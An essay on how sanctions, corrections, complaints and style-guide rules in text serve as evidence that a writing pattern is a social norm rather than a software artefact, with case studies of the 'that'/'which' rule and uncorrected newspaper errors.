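# Sanctions, corrections and comments about language as textual evidence of a norm

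## What separates a norm from a regularity, and what text can show

Written language is full of regularities, patterns that recur in a body of text whatever their cause. Some are norms, which the members of a group treat as standards, so that a departure counts as a mistake or an offence. Others are artefacts of tools, habits or data processing, and nobody upholds them as standards. Legal philosophers, translation scholars and, lately, researchers on language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage) have all had to explain how a norm differs from a mere regularity.

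On almost any web page, a single space separates one sentence from the next. This could be a norm, since one space is the rule in *The Chicago Manual of Style* and many people scold colleagues who learned on a typewriter to type two. But to someone who saw only the pages, it could just as well be an artefact of software. Web browsers by default display any run of ordinary spaces in a page's source as a single space, and programs that extract text from pages often do the same. Most pages would therefore look the same even if every writer on the web typed two spaces.

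A person who wonders about the cause can watch a typist, open the page's source or ask an editor. A language model trained on a web corpus, a large collection of text taken from web pages and filtered, has only the text. The cause hardly matters for predicting the next character, since a single space is the right prediction either way. It matters when somebody asks the model to correct a manuscript or to say whether a writer has made a mistake. A model that mistook an artefact for a norm would correct people who had done nothing wrong, and one that made the opposite mistake would leave in what an editor would strike out. To tell the two apart, the model can use what people wrote about the pattern as well as the pattern itself.

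### Habit and rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew the distinction that most later writers start from, between a group that has a rule and one that merely has a habit. In both cases, most members behave alike most of the time. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, sets out Hart's three differences. First, a habit requires only that behaviour converge, whereas a group that accepts a rule regards deviations as faults open to criticism. Second, its members take the deviation itself as a good reason for criticising. Third, at least some of them see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, an attitude Hart called the internal aspect of rules.

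*In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan 2021) illustrates the attitude with two regularities in how people cross a street. Most people walk rather than skip, and most cross at a crosswalk. Skipping strikes an onlooker as unusual. Jaywalking may too, but the onlooker may also think that the jaywalker did something impermissible. Hart had only this second reaction in mind.

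Anyone who has only text can't observe the attitude directly, so its outward signs matter a good deal. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, collects these signs from Hart's book. People who accept a rule conform to it, criticise others and sometimes themselves for breaking it, do not criticise one another for such criticism, and use words such as "ought", "must", "right" and "wrong". He gives saying "um" as an example of a regularity without these signs, since hardly anyone has ever reproached himself for saying it too seldom. Hart allowed that people may accept a rule out of self-interest, tradition or the mere wish to do as others do, so a copy editor who enforces a comma rule she privately thinks silly still counts as accepting it.

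Hart also distinguished internal statements, which express the speaker's own acceptance of a rule ("You ought to take off your hat in church"), from external statements, which report that some group accepts a rule. A web corpus contains both. "Americans put the comma inside the quotation marks" is an external statement. A reader can learn of the norm from it even if the writer does not follow that norm, but the writer may be wrong about what Americans accept.

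However, people can also criticise departures from a practice that has no rule behind it, and many philosophers have taken this to refute Hart's account. The objection comes from Geoffrey Warnock (1971). In the version that Adams discusses, people step back from the kerb when a heavy vehicle passes, and they wait for the "WALK" sign at busy crossings. In both cases they criticise those who don't, but only the waiting has a rule behind it. People step back because there is nearly always good reason to. Kaplan makes the same objection with baseball (Warnock's own case was cricket). Fielders move in when a weak batter is up, and everyone thinks it a mistake if they stay put. No rule of the game requires them to move in, whereas a rule does require the batter to leave after three strikes.

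Kaplan knows of two published replies, by Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green, both from 1999 and both largely ignored. They hold that there is an unwritten rule about where fielders should stand, and that it seems not to be a rule only because it exists alongside rules anyone can look up. Kaplan finds this persuasive. Adams answers differently, arguing that reasons adjust behaviour to circumstances more finely than rules do. How far a person should step back depends on the size and speed of the vehicle, while the sign reads only "WALK" or "DON'T WALK".

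Adams's reply also applies well to writing. Editors object both to ninety-word sentences and to "it's" where the author meant "its". Whether a ninety-word sentence is a fault depends on the sentence and the reader, but "it's" for "its" is always wrong, so one can look at whether the critics' verdict changes with the circumstances. Warnock's objection is only a limited problem for telling norms from artefacts. People step back from the kerb on purpose, and others would object if they stopped doing so, but neither is true of spaces that a browser has removed. The objection matters more when a model infers rules from criticism, because one that treated every criticism as evidence of a flat rule would turn "this sentence is too long" into a word limit.

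Shapiro and Adams also disagree about what Hart was explaining, and the disagreement affects how to interpret an absence of criticism. On Shapiro's reading, Hart stated the conditions under which a social rule exists: members of a group engage in a practice and take the internal point of view towards it. On Adams's reading, Hart described what it is to accept a rule and never said what a rule is, and the dispositions that go with acceptance are evidence of the rule but do not constitute it. Even on Shapiro's reading, an absence of criticism doesn't show that there is no rule, because Shapiro, following Hart's own postscript, treats acceptance as a standing disposition to criticise, and that disposition produces no criticism while nobody deviates.

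### Sanction or acceptance

Before Hart, the leading theories of law put sanctions first. A sanction here is a response that penalises a departure or rewards conformity, from a rebuke to the removal of a post. John Austin took legal rules to be threats backed by sanctions, Hans Kelsen took them to be directives telling courts to apply sanctions, and Oliver Wendell Holmes considered law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who wants to know only what will happen to him. Shapiro thinks all three left out the person who follows the rule because it is the rule. He adds that a legal system could not exist unless at least its officials accepted something, and that people who merely feared threats would not talk as people under law do. They would think themselves free to disobey whenever they could get away with it, and would have no ground for criticising others who did.

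In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a person follows a social norm on condition that she has two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow it. The normative expectation is that enough other people think she ought to follow it, and may penalise her if she does not. "Everybody writes 'email' without a hyphen now" expresses an empirical expectation, whereas "Reviewers will think you careless if you write 'e-mail'" expresses a normative one. Only normative expectations help to tell a norm from an artefact, since people can also form accurate empirical expectations about artefacts, such as what a browser will do to spaces.

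*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) makes sanctions central again, though in a much milder sense than Austin's. It calls a behaviour normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its alternative. In this theory, a pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent, and generic if it holds among strangers across a large group, not just within a family. A sanction here is any utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval, even if its target never hears it. For example, someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately teaches the friend something about how prime ministers ought to behave, even though the remark has no effect on the prime minister.

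The theory models a person as a predictor, rather like a language model, that completes a situation with a likely action on the basis of memory. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, the longer early version, put sensitivity to sanctions as an inequality:

p(a | situation, memory in which a met with sanction s) < p(a | situation, memory in which it did not)

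Remembering that one person did something and another signalled disapproval makes someone less likely to do it, even if they have never been sanctioned for it themselves.

When sanctions are this mild, the disagreement with Hart's side is smaller, because Shapiro would count a disapproving remark to a friend as a sign of acceptance. Leibo and colleagues still differ in requiring a pattern of such remarks among strangers, so a single letter to the editor does not make a norm, and in not asking what the people making the remarks have in mind. Leaving attitudes out suits textual evidence, because a corpus contains only the remarks.

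A complaint about a word normally has to quote it, which can distort a corpus count. "Never write 'irregardless'" adds another "irregardless" to the corpus, and a count that ignored the difference between use and mention (employing an expression and quoting it to talk about it) would treat the complaint as support for the word. Outsiders also can't always recognise a sanction. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada and missed their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public until they resorted to stronger ones. A bare "[sic]" after a quoted word is a similar warning, and a reader who has never seen one won't recognise it.

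Norms can also be studied without relying on comments about language. Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, start from a definition by Westra and colleagues, for whom a normative regularity is a pattern of conformity that a community maintains socially. If animals in a dry landscape all gather at one water source, the landscape is enough to explain it, and nobody need be maintaining the pattern. Likewise, the browser that collapses spaces is enough to explain the uniform spacing. Anagnou and colleagues add that the behaviour must be one of several equilibria possible in the same environment. They think competition for a shared resource fails this condition because, although each competitor puts pressure on the others, every population ends up at the same greedy maximum.

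Applying their condition to text means looking for groups that share tools but still differ. American and British editors use much the same keyboards and browsers, yet many of them place the comma on opposite sides of a closing quotation mark, so the keyboard is probably not the reason. But groups rarely share every tool. A spelling checker set to American English, for example, is a different tool from one set to British English.

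### The texts, and what people say about them

Translation scholars faced the problem of evidence in practice because they wanted to recover the norms of translators they could not interview. In *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation*, Toury (1995) names two sources: textual, meaning the translations themselves, and extratextual, meaning everything people say about translating, including prescriptive theories, reviews, and statements by translators, editors and publishers. He clearly gives the translations more weight, because they are the primary products of norm-governed behaviour. Statements about norms are only by-products, partial and biased, and they lean towards propaganda because they come from interested parties. People who formulate a norm usually want to control what others do, not merely describe it. Translators also describe their intentions after finishing the work, may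 not know their own practice well, and sometimes mean to deceive.

Toury still wants scholars to use the pronouncements, but to compare them with each other and check them repeatedly against the patterns in actual translations.

Toury's ranking needs some adjustment for the web. He assumed that a person chose the words in the text, and he says it makes sense to assume a norm only where people could have behaved differently and their choices are not random. Spacing on a displayed web page doesn't meet the first condition, because the browser leaves the writer no choice. He also held, while cautioning against pushing the point too far, that the more frequent a phenomenon is, the more likely it is to reflect a strong norm. But a software artefact can reach a frequency close to 100 per cent, which few norms do, because browsers generally apply their rules more consistently than people follow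 norms. For web text, the by-products may therefore be more informative than the primary products, despite their bias. The two sources also overlap, since a complaint about spacing is itself a text that contains spacing.

He borrows a graph from the American sociologist Jay Jackson that shows what one would ideally like to know. The horizontal axis shows a range of behaviour, and the vertical axis shows how much members of a group approve or disapprove of each point in that range. The height of the curve is the intensity of the norm, and the stretch above zero is the range that the group tolerates. In a newsroom where people care about spacing, the curve would be high at one space and below zero at two. For an artefact, it would be flat at zero. A complaint gives one point on this curve, from one member of the group, while a count of single and double spaces gives none.

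Another translation scholar, Chesterman, turns the two sources into a procedure in *A note on norms and evidence*. He points out that "norm" has a weak descriptive sense (what people generally do) and a stronger causal one (what makes them do it). To claim a norm in the causal sense, a researcher has to link an observed regularity to evidence of normative force, which may be a statement of belief, criticism of someone who broke the norm, or a statement of the norm itself. The norm is then a testable explanatory hypothesis. Both the regularity and the evidence of force are needed, because a regularity alone could have another cause, such as a water source, and a stated norm that matches no regularity could be one person's wish.

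### Six kinds of comment

Metacommentary is text about how text is or should be written, and here it includes rules and requests for correction. The table lists six features a reader might search for. The examples are invented and all concern the single space.

| Feature | Example | What it shows if sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Style guide | "Use one space after a full stop." | An institution wants this from the people who write for it |
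| Other rule statement, such as a forum rule or the settings of a linter (a program that reports code breaking set rules) | "Posts with double spacing go back to the author." | Somebody with authority over a place or project has fixed a standard there |
| Correction | An editor changes two spaces to one, or asks the author to | The corrector holds one form to be right and thinks the change worth the trouble |
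| Complaint | "Who still hits the space bar twice?" | The writer disapproves, and expects readers to see why |
| Apology | "Sorry about the double spaces, I learned on a typewriter." | The writer accepts the standard, or expects readers to apply it |
| Tool-blaming comment | "I typed two, the site removes one." | The writer takes software to be the cause and disowns the result |

The condition "if sincere" excludes quite a few comments, including jokes, parodies and posts by people who enjoy arguing. Even sincere comments vary in how strongly they indicate that a norm exists.

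Style guides are the easiest evidence of norms to find and the most likely to overstate which norms exist. Adams stresses that a legal rule can be valid while everyone ignores it, as with jaywalking in some towns, because its validity depends on who enacted it and not on who obeys it. Similarly, a publisher's style guide proves only that the publisher has issued the rule. By contrast, Adams follows Hart in counting the rules of a natural language among the customary rules that exist only if people accept them, so a style guide cannot create one by printing it.

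A single complaint shows one person's disapproval. Hart's second difference concerned whether the group accepts the deviation as a good reason for criticism, and to judge that one has to read the replies. An apology in reply to "Who still hits the space bar twice?" makes the complaint much stronger evidence of a norm, while "Who cares?" makes it weaker. If several people criticize the complainer for complaining, Shapiro's third sign is missing. Apologies are probably the best of the six kinds of evidence, since a writer gains little by inventing a fault of his own, though some are mere politeness. They fit Shapiro's remark about self-criticism and Bicchieri's normative expectation equally well.

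When a writer blames a tool for a pattern, the comment is evidence against a norm for that pattern. It is the only item in the table that suggests the pattern is an artefact, though the writer may be wrong about the cause or may want an excuse. A person who disowns one form usually considers another form proper, so the comment is also weak evidence of a norm for that other form.

Complaints, too, can be evidence for one norm and against another. "Who still hits the space bar twice?" is evidence for a norm of one space and against a norm of two. People who complain about "um" show that they hold speakers to a standard of fluent speech without it, and the volume of their complaints is not evidence that "um" is a norm. A complaint shows that the form is not a norm among the people who complain, but not that the form is an artefact. Toury observes that a culture often has three sets of norms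 side by side, each with its followers: the mainstream one, the remnants of an older one and the beginnings of a new one. Two spaces may be a remnant, and the typist may have a manual that prescribes them.

### What finding or not finding a comment is worth

Let E be the result that a search of the corpus finds at least one comment treating the pattern as a standard. The likelihood ratio of E is the probability of E if the regularity is a norm, divided by the probability of E if the regularity is an artefact.

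LR(E present) = P(E | norm) / P(E | artefact)

A search that finds nothing has a ratio of its own.

LR(E absent) = (1 − P(E | norm)) / (1 − P(E | artefact))

The odds after the search equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The single space on web pages has a ratio very close to 1 as evidence about what writers care about, because the browser would produce it whether or not they cared about it.

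The probability of E for an artefact is not zero, because people rationalise the patterns they see. Someone might notice that all web pages have single spaces and tell a newcomer that this is the rule, when in fact browsers produce the pattern. A stray remark of this kind is a false alarm, but if enough others repeat it and begin to correct each other, the machine-made form has become a norm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a search finds such a comment for 30 per cent of norms and 2 per cent of artefacts. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, and finding none has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71. Someone who starts from even odds and finds a comment should move to odds of 15 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent that the pattern is a norm. If they find none, the probability should fall only slightly, from 50 to about 42 per cent.

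The even starting odds are also an assumption. If only one in ten of the regularities under study were norms, the same comment would raise the probability that a given one is a norm from 10 per cent to about 63, and finding nothing would lower it to about 7.

The two ratios are sensitive to different errors. Doubling the false alarms from 2 to 4 per cent halves the ratio for presence, to 7.5, but barely changes the ratio for absence, which becomes 0.73. This is a problem because rare false alarms are hard to estimate, and filters that remove comments from a web corpus can change both percentages at once. Multiplying by 15 for each comment found is valid only if the comments are independent. Two independent comments would give a ratio of 225, but ten complaints in a thread are often replies to one another, and a style guide that five hundred sites have copied should count only once.

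Finding no comments is informative only when a norm would very likely have produced some. If the chance of a comment were 90 per cent instead of 30, finding none would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.10 and would lower the probability of a norm from 50 per cent to about 9. For the chance to be that high, people must often depart from the pattern, and others must notice and object in writing that the corpus covers. Some norms never meet these conditions. Leibo and colleagues call a norm implicit when the people who share it agree on cases but cannot state it as a single standard, as with how close to stand in conversation. Nobody will find a rule statement for such a norm, though there may be sanctions. Other norms, such as writing English from left to right, are broken so rarely that even sanctions are scarce.

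## "That" and "which" in edited English

By contrast, most major usage guides have a rule about the choice between "that" and "which" in American prose. The rule concerns relative clauses, which describe a noun. A restrictive clause identifies the thing the writer means: "The coat that I wore yesterday is still wet." A non-restrictive clause adds a detail about a thing the reader can already identify, and writers put it between commas: "My coat, which cost forty pounds, is still wet." Under the rule, "which" belongs only in non-restrictive clauses, so "The coat which I wore yesterday is still wet" is a mistake. The rule does not apply after a preposition, where only "which" is possible ("the coat in which I travelled").

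Published American writing now mostly follows the rule that restrictive clauses take "that" rather than "which". Writers and editors may be upholding the rule. They may also just be writing more as they talk, since people seldom use "which" in restrictive clauses in speech, and written English has been moving closer to speech for decades. Either explanation would produce the same pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence that the rule is a norm.

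The wording of the rule in usage guides suggests how established it was. *Sacred That and Wicked Which* (Bohmann and Schultz 2011) quotes several well-known guides. In his 1926 *Dictionary of Modern English Usage*, H.W. Fowler thought there would be much gain in clarity "if writers would agree to regard that as the defining relative pronoun". Writers had presumably not yet agreed, so the standard was probably still a proposal. *The Elements of Style*, William Strunk's manual as revised by E.B. White in 1959, advises careful writers to "go which-hunting", but White also concedes that restrictive "which" is common and occasionally preferable. The fifteenth edition of *The Chicago Manual of Style*, as quoted in *Imposing a Norm* (Pillière 2018), instead describes what happens "in polished American prose", as though the matter were settled.

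The idea is older than Fowler. *Relative complexity in scientific discourse* (Hundt, Denison and Schneider 2012) reports that William Cobbett allowed both words in 1823, while the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain accepted only "that" in 1863. It adds that British guides have traditionally objected instead to "that" in non-restrictive clauses.

### How far usage moved

Hinrichs, Szmrecsanyi and Bohmann (2015), in *Which-hunting and the Standard English Relative Clause*, measured the change with four matched corpora: an American and a British corpus from 1961 and another such pair from 1991–92. Each has about a million words of published text, in samples of roughly 2,000 words from the press, general prose, academic writing and fiction. The linguists collected 16,868 restrictive clauses in which the writer could have chosen either "that" or "which". They used only clauses describing things,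 since clauses about people often take "who".

They call the shift from "which" to "that" massive and find American English in the lead. In earlier work on the same corpora, Bohmann and Schultz also counted clauses that omit the word ("the coat I wore"). The frequency of this form hardly changed, so "that" gained at the expense of "which". By 1991 "which" had become by far the least frequent of the three options in American texts. British writers were moving the same way, but much more slowly.

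A comparison of two other large corpora shows that the British use "which" nine times as often as Americans, the copy editor Jonathon Owen reports in *How Copy Editors Are Killing Restrictive "Which"*, an article for the website Visual Thesaurus. American newspapers use it at only a quarter of the general American rate.

Bohmann and Schultz take the gap as evidence that the guides have influenced usage. American students meet the rule in handbooks for compulsory first-year writing courses, and newspaper columnists repeat it, whereas Britain has had much less of either. This is reasonable evidence, though the gap may instead exist because American prose became informal sooner.

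### Whether the same writers obey other rules

If writers chose "that" because a guide told them to, they should also tend to follow the guide's other advice. Hinrichs and colleagues tested this prediction. In an earlier conference abstract, Hinrichs and Szmrecsanyi list the four other usage points they examined: active or passive verbs, "shall" or "will", prepositions at the end of a sentence, and split infinitives.

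The method was logistic regression, which estimates how several features together change the odds of an outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a clause has "that". Each x is a feature, such as the year, the country or the proportion of passive verbs in the text, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio. If the ratio for a feature is 2, one more unit of that feature doubles the odds of "that" if the other features stay the same. The features overlap. Academic texts, for example, tend to have both more passives and more "which", so without the regression one could mistake an effect of genre for an effect of obedience.

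Bohmann and Schultz fitted separate models for "which" and "that", so each ratio compares one word with both alternatives. They included genre, the length of the clause, its distance from the noun, the variety of the vocabulary and several other features. An interaction between year and country let the two varieties of English change at different speeds. They also counted personal pronouns as a measure of informality, because pronouns seemed to have little to do with style advice.

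As predicted, texts with fewer passives had more "that". Contrary to prediction, so did texts with more prepositions at the end of a sentence or before other punctuation, a placement many teachers have condemned. This feature had the largest weight of any in the models. The 2015 study likewise found that a preference for "that" went with avoiding the passive but not with obeying the other rules. The conference abstract had claimed that users of "that" came closer to following all the rules between the 1960s and the 1990s. Since the published article reports a link only for the passive, the earlier claim should count for little.

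The finding about prepositions distinguishes between these explanations better than the finding about passives. Writers who follow style guides avoid passives, but so do informal writers, so both explanations predict the link with passives about equally well. Only writers who follow the guides would be expected to avoid ending a clause with a preposition, as in "the house that I looked at", and the data fit informal writing better. Other results agree with this: "which" was most common in academic writing and "that" in fiction, and texts with many personal pronouns had less "which".

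Hinrichs and colleagues therefore describe the change as a drift towards informal style, backed by institutions. The Linguistic Society of America's press release, *Which-hunting and the hegemony of style guides*, draws the general lesson that prescriptive grammar succeeds best when it recommends the more informal option. That may well be true, but it is based on only a handful of rules.

There are also reasons not to make too much of the prepositions. Bohmann and Schultz suspect that the rule against ending sentences with them is dying out, and they quote a standard grammar according to which only some of the more old-fashioned manuals still contain it. A writer who follows a newer manual could therefore end sentences with prepositions without breaking its rules. Part of the link may also come from English grammar, which doesn't allow "the house at that I looked". A writer who changes "which"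 to "that" in "the house at which I looked" has to move the preposition to the end.

People don't adopt a guide as a whole. An editor may enforce the rule about "which" on every page and never think about prepositions. A failed test is therefore good evidence that people don't follow the guides in full, but only weak evidence that any one rule lacks force.

### When the change began

The dates provide a separate test of whether the rule caused the change, because a rule cannot cause a change that began before anyone had heard of it. In Language Log's *A quantitative history of which-hunting* (2012), the linguist Mark Liberman reproduced a former classmate of Owen's counts of nouns followed by "that" and a verb, and of nouns followed by "which" and a verb. Until about the 1920s the two were almost equally frequent. Then "which" fell steeply and "that" rose. Liberman thought it plausible that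 the trend accelerated around 1959, when White's revision of *The Elements of Style* appeared.

White's book can't have started the change, which was already more than thirty years old, but Fowler's could have, judging by the dates alone. Bain's rule of 1863 apparently had no such effect, since the two forms remained about equal for another sixty years. One of Liberman's readers recalled learning the rule in a first-year English class in 1953–54, so at least one teacher was passing it on before White did.

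Liberman returned to the question in Language Log's *Which-hunting* (2015), using counts from Google Books. The curves appeared to bend close to 1959. British books showed about the same rise in "that" as American ones, but a smaller fall in "which". He noted that these searches also catch phrases that are not relative clauses, like "the idea that". Narrower searches showed that some kinds of relative clause became rarer overall between 1900 and 1970 or 1980, so part of the fall in "which" reflects a fall in relative clauses. In some plots, the decline in relative clauses reversed sharply around 1965, probably for reasons unrelated to White. Liberman concluded that which-hunting may have begun under Fowler's influence and that *The Elements of Style* seems to have boosted it strongly. A single bend near the book's publication date is fairly weak evidence for that boost, as much else about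 written English was changing at the time.

Over a longer period the change looks like a reversal, since Hundt and colleagues describe a gradual movement in writing from "that" to "which" and "who" that turned round in the twentieth century. If guides mattered, we would expect a reversal soon after Fowler's book. But speech had never adopted "which", so writing that moved closer to speech would lose the word even if no guide had mentioned it. D'Arcy and Tagliamonte (2010), in *Prestige, accommodation, and the legacy of relative who*, found that of "which" and "who", only "who" is still productive in restrictive clauses in standard urban speech.

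It is hard to tell a guide that causes a change from one that endorses a change already under way. Bohmann and Schultz mention the same difficulty with "shall" and "will". Usage matched what grammarians recommended from the seventeenth century onwards, but it remains unclear whether the grammarians began the change or reinforced it. A change that speeds up after a guide appears, and does so most where people read the guide, is better evidence of influence than a match between the guide and usage alone. The American lead fits this pattern. But Hundt and colleagues found that "which" was still more common than "that" in restrictive clauses in twentieth-century American scientific texts, despite a slight decline. Their sample for the century was only 142 clauses, and they treated it as one period, so a late change could be hard to see.

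*Processing and prescriptivism as constraints on language variation and change* (Labat, Kotze and Szmrecsanyi, 2023) examines 8,283 restrictive clauses from British and Australian Hansard, the official reports of parliamentary debates, for 1901, 1935, 1965, 1995 and 2015. The sample includes only clauses that describe things and have the relative word as their subject ("a bill that failed"). "That" became more common in both countries, especially in Britain, where "which" had been comparatively frequent early in the twentieth century. Period and country were the most important predictors of which word was used, followed by features that affect how easily people process a clause. Predictors associated with prescriptive rules generally mattered less.

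According to Owen, the rule never caught on in Britain, yet "that" rose strongly in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. This makes it harder to argue that the rule caused most of the rise. Still, the importance of the period shows only when people's choices changed. If the rule had slowly gained influence, some of that influence would appear in the statistical model as an effect of the period. Hansard is also edited, and its editors may have been stricter about the rule than the members whose speeches they prepared.

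### What editors change

The other corpora of published writing have the same problem, because a "that" in them may be the author's or the copy editor's. For his master's thesis, Owen compared manuscripts with their edited versions. In just under 35,000 words of unedited text, he found 106 cases of restrictive "that" and 20 of "which" where either word was possible. Editors changed 12 of the 20 to "that". In a comment on Liberman's 2012 post, written while the work was in progress, he had said that editors made this change about 75 per cent of the time and that it was the most frequent usage change in his material.

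The authors had chosen "that" in 84 per cent of cases before a copy editor saw the text, and editing raised the share to 94 per cent. That increase looks moderate, but the ratio of "that" to "which" nearly tripled, from about 5 to 1 to more than 14 to 1. With only twenty cases, the true rate of correction could easily be anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent. Owen adds that most published text goes through at least two rounds of editing, and he had measured only one.

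The 84 per cent doesn't measure what authors would do without the rule. Many had learned it at school, and others had probably accepted the suggestions of Microsoft Word's grammar checker, which Owen describes as ruthless on this point. Hundt and colleagues report signs that British academic writing has recently been catching up with American, and they think grammar checkers may be responsible. If they are right, grammar checkers have spread an American norm to texts by people who may never have accepted it, or even known of it.

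Not all American editors enforced the rule. Pillière describes a 1970s experiment, *One Book/Five Ways*, in which five North American university presses edited the same manuscript about houseplants. Its American author often used restrictive "which", so "that" was not simply an American habit. The editors at MIT and North Carolina changed "Plants which produce rhizomes" to "Plants that produce rhizomes". The editors at Texas and Chicago mostly left such clauses alone, even though Chicago publishes the manual that would later present "that" as the mark of polished prose. Since all the presses started with the same text, these differences must have come from their editing.

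Pillière also asked copy editors about their reasons. She showed 133 from the United States and 48 from the British Isles two versions of a sentence from Zadie Smith's novel *White Teeth*, about a man and the scooter "that he polished twice a day" or "which he polished twice a day". Among the Americans, 62 per cent preferred "that", compared with 38 per cent of the British and Irish. Another 38 per cent of the British and Irish had no preference. The example was not ideal because, as Pillière notes, the man is unlikely to have owned several scooters, so the clause reads as non-restrictive, and many of the Americans objected to the missing comma rather than to the word.

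Their explanations are better evidence than the percentages. Words like "need" and "should", which Hart counts among the signs that people accept a rule, were frequent in the American answers and rare in the others. One American reported following the convention "to avoid the accusation that I'm ignorant of it", which is almost exactly what Bicchieri means by a normative expectation. Another made the distinction because three style manuals prefer it, and added "I don't personally care". One of the British and Irish editors called the difference pedantic.

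### What a published rule proves

The rule about "which" proves that someone upholds a standard or, like Fowler, hopes to establish one. This supports Toury's warning about people who state norms. The rule does not prove that the standard produced the pattern in a corpus, even where the pattern matches it. A rule for prose has usually depended on teachers and editors willing to enforce it, whereas a program can apply a style rule for code to every line.

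Other rules have had less success. Bohmann and Schultz cite research finding that eighteenth-century grammarians slightly and temporarily affected the use of the subjunctive in Britain but could not stop its decline. Critics of "hopefully" in the sense of "I hope that" failed to keep it out of British English. Anyone who inferred usage from the guides would have been wrong in both cases. "That" had the advantage of already being the word people used in speech, so its success is weak evidence of the power of guides in general.

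A reader could conclude from the guides and a corpus of recent American books that restrictive "that" is a norm in edited American prose, and the corrections that Owen counted and the answers that Pillière collected confirm this. But the rule doesn't account for the whole shift, and it doesn't make "which" a mistake in a British novel or an American essay from 1910. The best evidence for the norm is missing from the corpus, because a published sentence with "that" doesn't show whether the author originally wrote "which".

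## Newspaper corrections and the errors left uncorrected

The copy editors who changed "which" to "that" worked before publication, so readers never saw the original word. Newspapers also correct factual errors after publication, and they print some of those corrections. The norm is well established. The Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics tells journalists to "Admit mistakes and correct them promptly". Most American newspaper editors and reporters believe that a correction "always" follows a detected error, according to an essay by the journalism scholar Scott Maier in *Let's Talk*, a 2009 issue of Nieman Reports. A wrong date is an error whether or not anyone corrects it, so researchers can count errors and corrections separately and measure how often a breach of a strong norm leaves a visible trace.

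### What a correction contains

The Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei* words its corrections with the formula "'X' was an error for 'Y'". One notice corrected "Washington State" to "Oregon State", and another corrected "per barrel" to "per gallon". Both are among the 234 notices that Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara sorted by type of error in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026). American notices vary more. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times corrects factual errors. What about bigger controversies?* (2020) gives the *New York Times* example "He is Damian Lewis, not Damien". A 2010 notice on the journalism website Poynter admitted that a post had "misstated" the view of one publisher, who thought an online subscription should cost less than the print edition, not more.

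Such a notice is close to ideal evidence of a norm, because it gives both versions and says which one is wrong.

Explanations are much rarer. The Wilson Quarterly reports a study by Bugeja and Peterson of Iowa State University in which only 30 per cent of corrections specified when the error happened. Very few described how it came about, and virtually none said how the paper would prevent another.

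The notices quoted above don't apologise either; they only admit the error. Admitting it may even benefit the publisher. The *Washington Post*'s corrections policy states that "Confessing error enhances our credibility with readers", and the European Journalism Observatory points to studies in which American readers regard corrections as a way to regain credibility. Newspapers therefore have a reason to admit errors, especially small ones, but only because readers expect accuracy, so the notices are still good evidence of the norm.

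### Maier's count

Maier's study of corrections covered ten metropolitan dailies, including the *Miami Herald* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. According to Slate, researchers started on an arbitrary date and clipped every locally produced, bylined story from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400 from each newspaper (200 in two cases), or 3,600 in all. They left out sport, opinion, columns and reviews. They then sent a questionnaire to a main source in each story with first-hand knowledge of the events. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) adds that they posted the questionnaires only after collecting a newspaper's full set of stories, so that reporters wouldn't find out about the check.

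About 69 per cent of the sources replied. They identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories that received a reply. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of the 1,220, or 1.9 per cent, and no newspaper corrected more than 4.2 per cent of its flawed stories.

Maier presented these results in August 2007 in a paper whose title refers to "Two Percent of Factual Errors", but the 2 per cent is a share of stories. If each of the 23 corrections dealt with one error, the newspapers corrected less than 1 per cent of the errors.

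The study relied on the sources to identify errors. It counted only "hard" errors, such as wrong names and addresses, which should be hard to dispute, but some sources were probably mistaken. Even if they were wrong about half of the 1,220 stories, and all 23 corrections belonged to the other half, the correction rate would be only 3.8 per cent. A more serious limitation is that most of the errors were minor, such as an incorrect title or age. Stories with egregious errors seemed more likely to be corrected, but 23 cases are too few to establish this.

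### Why most errors stay uncorrected

Only 130 of the 1,220 sources said they had told the newspaper about the error. Many of the others thought it too trivial, and some expected a complaint to achieve nothing or even to bring reprisals. Their silence can't be the whole explanation, however, because complaining hardly helped. The 130 complaints led to four corrections, a success rate of 3.1 per cent, while the 1,090 stories without a complaint from the source received 19, or 1.7 per cent. Together these give the overall rate:

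0.107 × 0.031 + 0.893 × 0.017 ≈ 0.019

If all 1,220 sources had complained and succeeded at the same rate, the newspapers would have published about 38 corrections instead of 23. Four successes are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 per cent, but more than nine in ten complaints would fail at any rate in that range.

It is less clear why the newspapers did so little. Some reporters may have disagreed with the source about the facts, and others may not have wanted to admit a mistake in public. Some requests probably never reached anyone who would act on them. Maier's essay in Nieman Reports describes how, in 2009, the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman, Andy Alexander, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004. Alexander observed that reporters and editors could neglect such requests with little consequence.

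Many errors also go unnoticed because nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong. Iwamoto and colleagues planted errors in *Nikkei* articles and asked language models to mark the wrong words. GPT-5.4 scored only 52 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of marked words that were in fact wrong.

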